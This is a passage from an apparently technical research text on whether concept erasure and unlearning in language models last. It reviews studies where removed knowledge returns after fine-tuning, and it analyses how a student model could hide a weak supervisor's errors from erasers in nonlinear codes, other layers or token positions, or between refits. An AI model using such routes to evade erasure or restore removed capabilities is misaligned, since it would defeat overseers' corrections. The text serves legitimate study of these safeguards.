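The two-feature example can show the difference if the student's weight on the error feature s has two factors. Let h be the strength with which the earlier layers encode s, and g the weight that the output layer gives to that encoding, so that w_s = g·h. Training on the weak labels changes the factors at the rates

dg/dτ = λ(b − gh)·h and dh/dτ = λ(b − gh)·g.

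Suppose an erasure sets g to zero and leaves the encoding with strength h₀. These rates keep h² − g² constant, so the student's weight on s grows at the rate

dw_s/dτ = λ(b − w_s)·√(h₀⁴ + 4w_s²).

With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.5 as before, w_s returns to half its final value by about τ = 6.6 if the encoding is intact (h₀ = 1). If the erasure has also shrunk the encoding to a tenth of its strength, this takes until τ = 53, and at a hundredth, until τ = 99.

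By τ = 30, a run of ordinary length, w_s is above 0.47 in the student with the intact encoding, and that student is almost as inaccurate as its supervisor. In the student with the encoding at a tenth of its strength, w_s is only about 0.05 and the PGR is 0.99. But the two students give identical answers just after the erasure, because g is zero in both, so testing their answers at that point can't show how long the erasure will last.

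### Recovery in networks with readable weights

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, compared the two cases in networks small enough to inspect directly. They trained two-layer networks to decide whether a list of true-or-false variables satisfied a logical formula. Each formula had several clauses, each standing for one concept, and was satisfied if every variable in at least one clause was true. Some first-layer neurons in the trained networks had large weights on the variables of the clauses they detected, while others suppressed false alarms. The researchers could therefore read from the weights how a network encoded each clause.

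They erased clauses in three ways:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to increase its loss on the target clause.
- The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network to strengthen the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original.
- Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on data without the target clause.

Kodama and colleagues tuned each method so that the network missed every example of the target clause but still recognised the others. They then trained the networks again and measured recovery time, the number of epochs (passes through the data) until a network recognised 80% of the examples that satisfied the erased clause. They stopped after 60 epochs. The table shows median recovery times, excluding runs that never recovered, for formulas whose clauses shared no variables.

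| Erasure | Trained on the target clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

Gradient ascent and task vectors had barely changed the encoding. The cosine distance between the old and new weights, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones, averaged at most 0.017. The distilled networks had distances of about 1, as expected for networks that started from different random weights.

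The most surprising recoveries came from training only on other clauses, because this data contained no example of the erased one. When clauses shared variables, the share of runs that never recovered after gradient ascent fell from 54% to 17%, and every run recovered after the task-vector method, in a median of 6 epochs.

Of the networks in the experiment, the distilled one is closest to a network that never learned the clause. It learned the clause in 17 epochs when trained on that clause alone, but not within 60 epochs when the clause was mixed with the others. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new encoding of the other clauses left little room for one more. Sixty epochs may also have been too few, because the learning rate was fifty times lower during recovery than during distillation.

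Recovery time is also an imperfect measure because it counts only correct detections. A network that trains mainly on examples that satisfy a clause could reach the 80% threshold partly by answering "yes" more often.

### Whether the weights retrace their path

Kodama and colleagues proposed two explanations for why unrelated training can restore erased information. The erasure might be so shallow that almost any small disturbance undoes it. Or training on the other clauses might push the weights back towards their original values, because the clauses rely on some of the same features.

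To choose between them, the researchers looked at the weights that connect one neuron to the variables of one clause. Let d₀ be the change that the erasure made to these weights, and d_f the change during later training. The parallel fraction is

|part of d_f that lies along d₀| / |d_f|.

A change in a random direction would have an average parallel fraction of about 0.4 for clauses with four variables and 0.3 for clauses with eight. After task-vector erasure, Kodama and colleagues found averages between 0.91 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 1.00, and those for the erased clause ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. They concluded that later training tends to restore the original encoding, and that random drift does not explain the recovery well.

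The parallel fraction may exaggerate this tendency. In every example that satisfies a clause, all of the clause's variables are true, so gradient descent changes a neuron's weights on them by equal amounts. Erasing a clause and learning it again would then move those weights along the same line, even if the network had kept nothing of the old encoding. The parallel fraction also does not distinguish backward from forward movement along that line. The tiny cosine distances and short recovery times are therefore better evidence of restoration.

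### Pruned neurons and relocation to earlier layers

Lo, Cohen and Barez had earlier studied recovery in small language models in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They fine-tuned the models to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text, then ranked all neurons by how strongly each responded to place names. They set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models on the same task.

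In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, this pruning reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.915, and eight brought it to 0.928. The original model had needed only three epochs of fine-tuning to learn the task, so the rapid recovery could reflect either restoration or fast learning. The experiment can't distinguish between them because it had no comparison with a similarly damaged model that had never learned the task.

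The concept also moved between layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, while the share in layer 4 had risen from 14% to 20%. The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to similar concepts before. One originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after two epochs it responded to "Egyptian", "Maltese" and "Damascus".

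This kind of recovery falls between restoration and learning anew. The network builds on a weak encoding from a related feature instead of repairing the old neurons. In the example, this corresponds to an h₀ between zero and one.

There are reasons to be cautious about the relocation. Pruning removed the highest-ranked neurons, which were concentrated in the last layers, so the shift may partly reflect which neurons were left. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, the neurons that the ranking selected were less important than random ones. Removing the place-name neurons reduced F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number at random reduced it from 0.443 to 0.219. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers instead of concentrating in earlier ones.

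Even so, the result suggests that a test for re-emergence could miss a feature that has moved to another layer if it only probes the layer where the feature was erased.

### Facts that return without being taught again

Restoration is easier to show when the later training can't teach the missing information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They divided the facts into five groups, made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Any improvement on the fifth group had to come from information still in the weights.

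Their standard for removal is strict. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) the edited model's weights, removal requires the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) to be zero. In other words, the edited weights would have to be statistically the same if the answer had been different. The experiment estimates how far a method falls short of this by its recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

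The experiments covered three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One combined gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text. Another, RMU, disrupted the model's internal activations on unwanted text. The third trained the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, recovery rates were at least 88% for every method.

That figure somewhat overstates how much information survived, because it includes lucky guesses. The questions had four possible answers, so random guessing yields a score of about 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. The unlearned model would then have kept 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

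Deeb and Roger also checked their test using invented people with randomly chosen birth years. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored at most 31.2% after training on the other groups, so the retraining itself taught it very little. They then tested a case where the information was known to remain in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned the birthdays by training only the second half. Its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

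When the model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate remained high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. That is close to the score of a model that had never seen the birthdays, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, though they tested only one dataset of this kind.

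This difference matters for supervisor-error features. A student may have learned common human misconceptions during pretraining, and the result suggests these are hard to remove. Errors it learned during an earlier round of training on weak labels might be easier to remove permanently.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried to remove biology knowledge from two chat models and found that fine-tuning the edited models even on ordinary web pages could bring knowledge back.

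| Model and unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

LLMU is a form of gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other answers. After unlearning, the models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because they often gave no answer. When the first model in the table answered, it was right 47.2% of the time, which implies that it answered only about 16% of the questions. Web training therefore had to restore the model's ability to produce an answer more than its knowledge of biology. Doshi and Stickland likewise conclude that the methods had taught the models a filter. Web text contains some biology, and the experiment did not include a model that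 had never learned the subject for comparison, but so little training is unlikely to have taught that much biology from scratch.

### Why the form of a question matters

The recovery of erased information after training on harmless data is called benign relearning. One explanation is that the data share a topic with the erased material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that having a similar sentence structure to the erased material matters more.

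Their main test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They unlearned everything about 10 of these authors from a Llama 2 model, trained it on one of two datasets, and then tested whether it could give the 10 authors' full names. One dataset asked other questions about the same 10 authors, such as where they were born, while the other asked for the full names of different authors. The second dataset was closer in wording to the test questions, with a similarity of 0.45 compared with 0.23 for the first, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many characters must be edited to turn one text into another.

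Training on full-name questions about other authors consistently restored the erased names better than training on questions about the authors whose names had been erased (the "erased authors"). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other authors restored some names within a few updates, while training on the erased authors restored none. The questions about other authors did not contain the erased names, though those about the erased authors could, so the returning names must have come from information left in the model.

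Yoon and colleagues traced this to what unlearning had suppressed. They measured the model's loss separately on the standard wording of an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", and on the name itself. During unlearning, the loss on the standard wording rose faster than the loss on the name. The model had largely lost the wording that led to the name, and any training that restored the wording could make the name available again. The gradients were consistent with this account, since full-name questions about other authors pushed the unlearned model's weights in nearly the same direction as the erased questions would have.

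When the researchers paraphrased the unwanted questions in many ways before unlearning them, the loss rose about equally on the wording and the names. After 50 unlearning steps, the names no longer returned during later training.

Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose creators had concluded that a dataset's topic was decisive. In BLUR, models trained for one epoch on each dataset, so larger datasets received more updates. Yoon and colleagues gave all datasets the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way. Most of the advantage of related topics then disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the books. Taking the best of several noisy scores favours datasets whose effects fluctuate, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the recovery from filler text.

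Correct and mistaken weak labels answer the same kind of question in the same format. If an erasure hides a supervisor-error feature mainly by disrupting that format, even correct weak labels could bring the feature back. But training on correct labels would also penalise the feature whenever it led to a wrong answer. An eraser fitted to trusted examples with varied wording would be less likely to depend on the format.

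### Recovery while the edited weights stay frozen

Erased information can return even if the edited weights stay frozen, as long as the student can train other parameters. Yoon and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a network whose original weights stay frozen. Training the adapters recovered unlearned content faster and more effectively than full fine-tuning did.

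This also shows that recovery doesn't require the weights to return to their earlier values. An adapter can learn to compensate for the edit or use information that the edit didn't change.

Some work on image generators tests whether erased information remains without any further training. An image generator turns random noise into a picture. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise that would make an edited generator draw an erased object, such as a parachute, again. The search succeeded against eight erasure methods. The generator's weights stayed fixed, so it could not have learned the object anew.

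But the search began with noise derived from a picture of the object, so the noise may have supplied part of the missing information. Running the same search on a generator never trained on parachutes would show how much. The closest lesson for weak labels is that a student can have a feature that doesn't show in its ordinary answers but would show in its answers to unusual inputs.

### Collapse can look like resistance

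A model that doesn't relearn may be too damaged to learn. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) put 11 edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B through the same amount of relearning. They also measured how much each edit had changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to its weights, on both the unwanted text and general text.

| Effect of the edit | Number of models | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
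|---|---|---|
| Almost no change on the unwanted text | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on the unwanted text, small on general text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large changes on both | 3 | 0 to 1.2 |

Judged by relearning alone, the first group, which had lost almost nothing it could regain, looks as resistant as the last, which had lost its general abilities. For instance, gradient ascent raised one model's perplexity on general text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, by a factor of roughly a thousand. The models that relearned were the ones that had really changed and still worked.

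Across the 11 models, those that changed more on the unwanted text also tended to relearn more (rank correlation 0.65). This may be partly because edits that remove more accuracy leave more to regain.

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain why some methods lead to collapse. Gradient ascent makes the original answers as unlikely as possible, with no natural stopping point. In one example, they measured the log-likelihood, under the original model, of answers to a question about an invented author. The answer from a model retrained without the relevant data scored −1.00, while the answer from a collapsed model, which only repeated the word "keen", scored −1.50. An objective that rewards low likelihood would therefore rank the collapsed model higher.

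The retrained model is the better standard because it shows how a model would behave if it had never learned the material. Lu and colleagues found that the likelihoods it assigned to the forgotten answers varied widely, since the remaining data made some answers easier to guess than others. The equivalent for weak labels is a student trained on true labels. It would still make some of the weak supervisor's mistakes, because some questions mislead both models. A student that repeats none of those mistakes is not necessarily the best result of an erasure, and it may have lost other knowledge too.

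LEACE makes a minimal edit, so it is less likely than gradient ascent to cause collapse, but erasing at every layer can still badly damage a model, as it did Pythia 12B. A test of re-emergence should therefore measure both how accurate the student is where the supervisor is right and how often the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes.

### How relearning compares with training on weak labels

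None of these experiments trained a student on a weak supervisor's mistakes. The table lists three differences that affect whether their results carry over to that setting.

| Experiment | Erased content in the later training data | Type of edit | Comparison with a model that never learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodama and colleagues | All, some or none of the examples | Weight updates, or a new network | The distilled network, approximately |
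| Lo and colleagues | About 30% of the names to label | Zeroed weights | None |
| Deeb and Roger | None of the tested facts | Weight updates | Yes, for invented birthdays |
| Doshi and Stickland | Whatever biology general web text contains | Weight updates | None |
| Yoon and colleagues | None of the tested names in the full-name questions about other authors | Weight updates | None, but invented names are hard to guess |

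If the supervisor errs on 20% of examples, a fifth of the weak labels directly reward the student for repeating the supervisor's mistakes. This share of training data carrying the erased content is smaller than in the pruning experiment but far larger than in the experiments with unrelated text, where knowledge returned anyway. It also understates the pressure to repeat those mistakes late in training, when they account for nearly all of the remaining loss.

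A student that has truly lost an error feature can learn it again, because the weak labels keep supplying examples of it. Even perfect removal therefore only delays the feature's return, unless the mistakes follow a pattern that the student can't learn. By contrast, if Deeb and Roger's model had truly lost a birthday, training on other people's birthdays could not have brought it back.

How long erasure delays a feature's return depends on whether the student can reuse anything. In Kodama and colleagues' experiment, real removal made the greatest difference when the networks trained on all clauses together. That condition is the closest to training on weak labels, where the errors are only part of what the student has to learn.

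Nearly all of the unlearning methods here changed the weights by training, whereas a fixed LEACE projection stays in place while the student trains. The student therefore has to carry the feature past the projection in a direction it doesn't remove. If the layers below the projection still compute the feature, the student only has to learn to copy it into such a direction, which is likely to be easier than learning to compute it.

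In Glass and colleagues' chat models, the removed behaviour likewise returned mainly through a different mechanism, while the edit to the weights remained almost entirely intact. Kodama and colleagues, by contrast, describe the weights moving back in the direction they had come from. Comparing weights alone therefore can't show whether a feature has returned.

The parallel fraction can't distinguish these cases well either, because it measures the direction of the later change but not its size. A more useful measure would be the share of the edit that training has undone,

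share undone = −(d_f · d₀) / |d₀|²,

where the dot is the inner product, d₀ points from the original weights to the erased ones and d_f from the erased weights to the later ones. The share is 1 if training has fully reversed the edit and 0 if the weights have moved only in other directions. If a student repeats the supervisor's mistakes again while this share is near zero, it has either found another route to the old encoding or learned the feature anew.

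Editing the inputs prevents the student from restoring the erased information, because no trainable layer sees the unedited data. The slower learning that Quirke and Belrose measured after LEACE is therefore evidence about learning anew, not about how quickly a pretrained student would reroute a feature that its lower layers still compute.

Fast recovery shows restoration only if a model that never had the information would have taken longer, so the experiment needs a never-trained control. Deeb and Roger provide the clearest such control, using invented birthdays. O'Brien and colleagues provide a larger-scale one, using filtered models that had never learned the unwanted material. These models took far longer to learn it than models with safeguards added after pretraining, as one would expect if those safeguards had mostly hidden the knowledge.

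For weak labels, the control would be a student of equal ability that had never represented the supervisor-error feature. Researchers could invent an error pattern, teach it to only some students, erase it from those students and then train all of them on the same weak labels. This would not work for prompt length or common human misconceptions, because any capable language model has already been exposed to them in pretraining. Such features may have no available control, and the experiments with pretrained knowledge suggest that an erased encoding would usually return quickly.

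## Where the information goes when erasure is repeated

Repeated erasure stops linear predictors from recovering the residual error r, but only where an eraser is applied and only while its fit is up to date. The main objection is that the student still benefits from predicting the supervisor's mistakes, so it may encode them in a way the eraser doesn't cover. It could encode them nonlinearly, within groups of examples that share a true label, at other layers or token positions, or between refits.

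### Nonlinear encoding

Suppose a supervisor-error feature s is −1 or +1, equally often. One coordinate x of the student's representation is −1 or +1 at random when s is −1, and −3 or +3 at random when s is +1. Then x has a mean of zero in both classes, but its variance is 1 in the first and 9 in the second. Since x doesn't covary with s, LEACE changes nothing and no linear predictor beats a constant guess. But the quadratic predictor (x² − 5)/4 equals s exactly.

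A later layer can decode this with only two rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They can compute |x| − 2, which equals s, so the feature becomes linear again.

Training a network against an adversary should discourage such encodings, because the adversary can be nonlinear. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) warned early, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, that this often fails. They trained small recurrent networks on Twitter messages to predict either sentiment or whether a message mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the network's representation, and gradient reversal trained the network to defeat the adversary. The adversary's accuracy stayed near chance (50%). Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same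 data.

| Task and hidden attribute | New attacker, ordinary training | New attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Using a larger adversary, giving the adversary more weight, and using several adversaries at once helped somewhat, but none of these removed the attribute completely. Restarting the adversary at intervals, which resembles refitting an eraser, did not help further.

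The attributes in these tests were unrelated to the task, so the networks gained little from encoding them. When Elazar and Goldberg made race predictive of sentiment in a separate test without an adversary, the attacker's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. Weak labels also make the unwanted feature useful, so a student may encode it more strongly than the networks in the table did.

### Nonlinear erasers and their assumptions

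Some erasers guard against more predictors by expanding the representation into more features, such as squares and products of its coordinates, and erasing linearly from those. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this stops only predictors that are linear in the expanded features. A predictor that combines these features nonlinearly may still recover the erased information.

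Obliviator trains a series of encoders to reduce the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the concept. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. Estimating it from a finite sample requires assuming that any dependence is smooth, because sufficiently jagged functions can make unrelated data look dependent.

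Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use HSIC differently. Their encoder produces an erased representation, and a decoder reconstructs the original from it and the concept's value. Training minimises both the reconstruction error and the HSIC between the erased representation and the concept. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the concept, the erased representation keeps everything in the original except the concept.

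In a test on short biographies, gender was erased from BERT's representations until a classifier could predict it only about 56% of the time, roughly chance. A classifier for profession was still about 74% accurate. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator left profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it used profession labels during erasure.

The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else the representation should keep. It also applies to the whole population and doesn't guarantee that training on a finite sample will reach the ideal solution. Both methods edited frozen representations, so neither test shows what happens when a network keeps training on labels that reward the erased concept.

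With weak labels, r is also the wrong target for full independence. In the balanced task, the exact value of r reveals the true label, so a representation independent of r can't contain information about that label.

Erasing the flag h, which marks the supervisor's mistakes, doesn't work either. A representation that contains only the weak label is independent of h, because mistakes are equally common among weak labels of +1 and −1. Even a perfect test would find no trace of h in it, although the student copied every mistake. The eraser should instead make the representation independent of the weak label among examples with the same true label.

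### Leakage within groups that share a true label

A linear version of this requirement shows what ordinary erasure of r misses. When the true label has two values, the definition of r implies

Cov(X, r) = E[Cov(X, y_weak | y_true)].

Erasing r therefore makes the two within-group covariances average to zero, but each one can still be nonzero. With 20% errors in both groups, the covariance between h and the weak label is −0.32 among examples whose true label is +1, and +0.32 among the others. These cancel, so LEACE leaves the flag in place.

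He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied leakage within groups in frozen image models. In one test on 19,237 chest radiographs, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. They applied LEACE to the tube attribute once, then trained attackers to detect the tube. They measured the attackers' success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

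They also tested TC-LEACE, a variant that removes the attribute's linear signal separately within each task label. It deletes up to two directions and applies the same map to every example. The table shows the results for their main image model.

| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube within diagnosis groups, better of linear and nonlinear attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
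| Detecting a tube within diagnosis groups, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

A linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, scored exactly 0.5. Anyone relying on that probe as an audit would have approved representations from which an attacker could still detect treatment within diagnosis groups. Leakage was higher in a second test, on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. After LEACE, average within-group AUROC ranged from 0.860 to 0.900 across four image models, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original within-group leakage remained.

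Part of the conflict is unavoidable. He et al. prove that when the task and the attribute are associated, an edit that preserves a linear signal for the task can't remove the linear signal for the attribute both across the whole population and within each task group. Erasing the weak label itself would run into this conflict, because weak labels are mostly correct. Erasing r avoids it because r excludes the part of the weak label that the true label explains.

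TC-LEACE suits weak labels if the true label is the task and the weak label is the attribute. It then removes the linear flag h, which LEACE misses when it targets r, and keeps a separate direction for the true label. It also sets Cov(X, r) to zero, because the average of two zero covariances is zero. Fitting it requires correct labels only for the trusted sample.

TC-LEACE doesn't remove nonlinear leakage, which was most of what remained in both tests. The image models had also encoded the attributes nonlinearly without any training to evade an eraser. A pretrained student might similarly have a usable nonlinear encoding of the supervisor's mistakes before fine-tuning starts.

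### Layers and token positions without an eraser

A language model computes a representation for every token in its input, and its attention layers copy information between positions. An eraser applied only to the final token, where the model gives its answer, leaves the other positions unedited. A later attention layer could copy the error feature from one of them back to the final token.

Erasing at every layer can still leave part of the model's state unedited. The concept-scrubbing experiments in *LEACE* edited the input to each transformer block, right after a normalisation step. In these models, a running state also bypasses each block, and an eraser in that position doesn't change it. The output layer takes this state as input, so it needs its own eraser.

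Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how far a feature's influence can spread inside trained image classifiers. They used photographs of birds and cars in which the background, or an object beside the car, was a misleading cue. For each photograph, they made a matching version without the cue and ran both through the classifier. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matching version and measured how much of the cue's effect on the prediction disappeared.

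Replacement worked in early layers but usually failed in later ones. The median point of failure was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the classifier and dataset. By then, the cue's effect on the activations had spread beyond its original location in 80% to 89% of cases. Removing the cue from that location no longer removed its influence on the prediction.

A feature is readable if some predictor can recover it from a representation, and the network relies on it if changing the feature changes the network's answers. A probe can recover information that the network never uses, and it may find nothing at the erased location even though the answer depends on a copy elsewhere. The successful attacks by Elazar and Goldberg and by He and colleagues show that the features were readable, but not that the networks relied on them.

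Wang and Lu's result shows that ordinary networks spread out a cue's influence. They didn't erase a feature and then train the classifiers again, so the result doesn't show that training would create new copies that an eraser would miss.

*LEACE* reports a test that comes closer to that question. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies reduced the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier, a single linear layer, to the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158. This undid about two-thirds of the improvement, although a linear classifier still couldn't predict gender across the whole population. The gap compares men and women within the same profession, so erasing gender across the whole population doesn't control it.

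### Drift and sampling error between refits

Between refits, training changes the representation, and r can become linearly readable again. Suppose w_s = g·h, where h is now the strength of the leaked feature and g is the weight that later layers give it. A refit corrects the eraser, which resets h to zero but leaves g unchanged, so the feature's influence starts to return at the rate λb·g². If g doubles between refits, the influence starts to return four times as fast after the next one, so a refit interval that was short enough early in training may later be too long.

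A newly fitted eraser can also miss much of the signal if the trusted sample is small. He and colleagues show that the error left by a finite sample grows with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples used to fit the eraser. Suppose unlabelled data give the covariance matrix exactly, and let R² be the share of the variance of r that the best linear predictor could explain. The share of this linear signal left after erasure is then roughly

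(d/n) / (R² + d/n).

With 4,096 dimensions, 2,000 trusted examples and an R² of 0.5, about 80% remains. Using the whole training set to estimate the covariance with the weak labels would reduce this only to about 70% at a 20% error rate. Reducing it to 10% with trusted examples alone would take about 74,000 of them. These rough estimates suggest that a small trusted sample may be a bigger weakness than any sophisticated encoding by the student. Frequent refitting wouldn't help, because each new eraser would have the same sampling error.

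TC-LEACE needs even more data because it estimates a direction for each group separately. In the radiograph test, one group had only about 100 examples with a tube, and the map had to be fitted in 768 dimensions. On new images from that group, a linear attacker scored 0.651 after TC-LEACE, slightly higher than the 0.608 it scored after ordinary LEACE.

### Why the student may not use these routes

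The student benefits from a hidden encoding only if its final answer can depend on it. Consider a two-class student whose output layer is linear, with an eraser just before that layer. Let f be the student's log-odds and code the labels as 0 and 1. The cross-entropy loss is

L = E[log(1 + e^f)] − E[y_weak·f].

If the eraser keeps Cov(f, r) at zero, the second term depends on the weak labels only through their average and their relationship to the truth. The student therefore can't reduce the loss by encoding the mistakes in earlier layers, however complex the code. Once a later layer decodes the mistakes into a linear form, the last eraser removes them.

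This argument extends the earlier result for a frozen representation to a student whose layers all train. It holds only if the eraser is exact on the training distribution and gradients pass through the eraser's fit. If training treats the eraser as constant between refits, the gradient can still push the earlier layers towards the mistakes. If the eraser is inexact, the student can use whatever linear signal remains. The output layer's eraser therefore needs the most accurate fit, while erasers at other layers are extra protection.

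Supporters of repeated erasure can also argue that gradient descent tends to find simple features first. The variance-based code needs an earlier layer that makes the spread of x depend on s and a later layer that computes |x|. If neither exists, each has little use until the other develops, so learning starts slowly. A few passes of fine-tuning may end before the student has built both.

Quirke and Belrose's experiments only partly support this, because LEACE slowed learning in their image networks but didn't stop it. A pretrained student may also already have the nonlinear code. We can therefore only infer how often students would use such a code during weak-to-strong training.

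### Losing the truth along with the errors

A more thorough eraser can also remove more of the truth. In a two-dimensional example, the student's representation is X = u·t + v·s plus noise, where t is the truth, s is the error feature, u and v are unit vectors, and q is the cosine of the angle between them. The variances are 1 for t, 0.1 for s and 0.1 for the noise in each dimension. The table shows the share of the truth's variance that a linear head can explain.

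| Overlap q | Before erasing s | After erasing s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0 |

Moderate overlap does little harm because LEACE can use the remaining direction to recover the truth. As the two directions get closer to each other, what remains becomes too weak to distinguish from the noise.

Replacing the old map at each refit prevents deletions from accumulating, but training can still increase the overlap between the error and truth directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example with a continuously refitted eraser, the error direction turned until it matched the truth direction, and the next erasure would have removed both. The growing loss of truth information over many refits is an inference from such examples.

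The performance loss from a single erasure is easier to document. In the radiograph test, LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. Most of the LEACE loss came from hiding an attribute strongly associated with the diagnosis, so it overstates the likely loss from erasing r. The neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021 after LEACE, which suggests that much of the task information remained in nonlinear form.

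In a simulation, Simai and colleagues made one part of the content increasingly predictive of the concept and kept two other parts unrelated to it. Their eraser kept predictions of the concept near chance throughout. It preserved the unrelated parts almost perfectly but lost more of the related part as its association with the concept grew.

Weak labels may help the student repair some of this damage, because they are mostly correct and training on them also rewards relearning the truth. But sometimes one feature predicts both the right answers and the supervisor's mistakes. For example, confident answers may be more likely to be correct and also more likely to fool the supervisor. If the student cannot represent these two patterns separately, an eraser must either leave some of the error in place or remove some of the truth.
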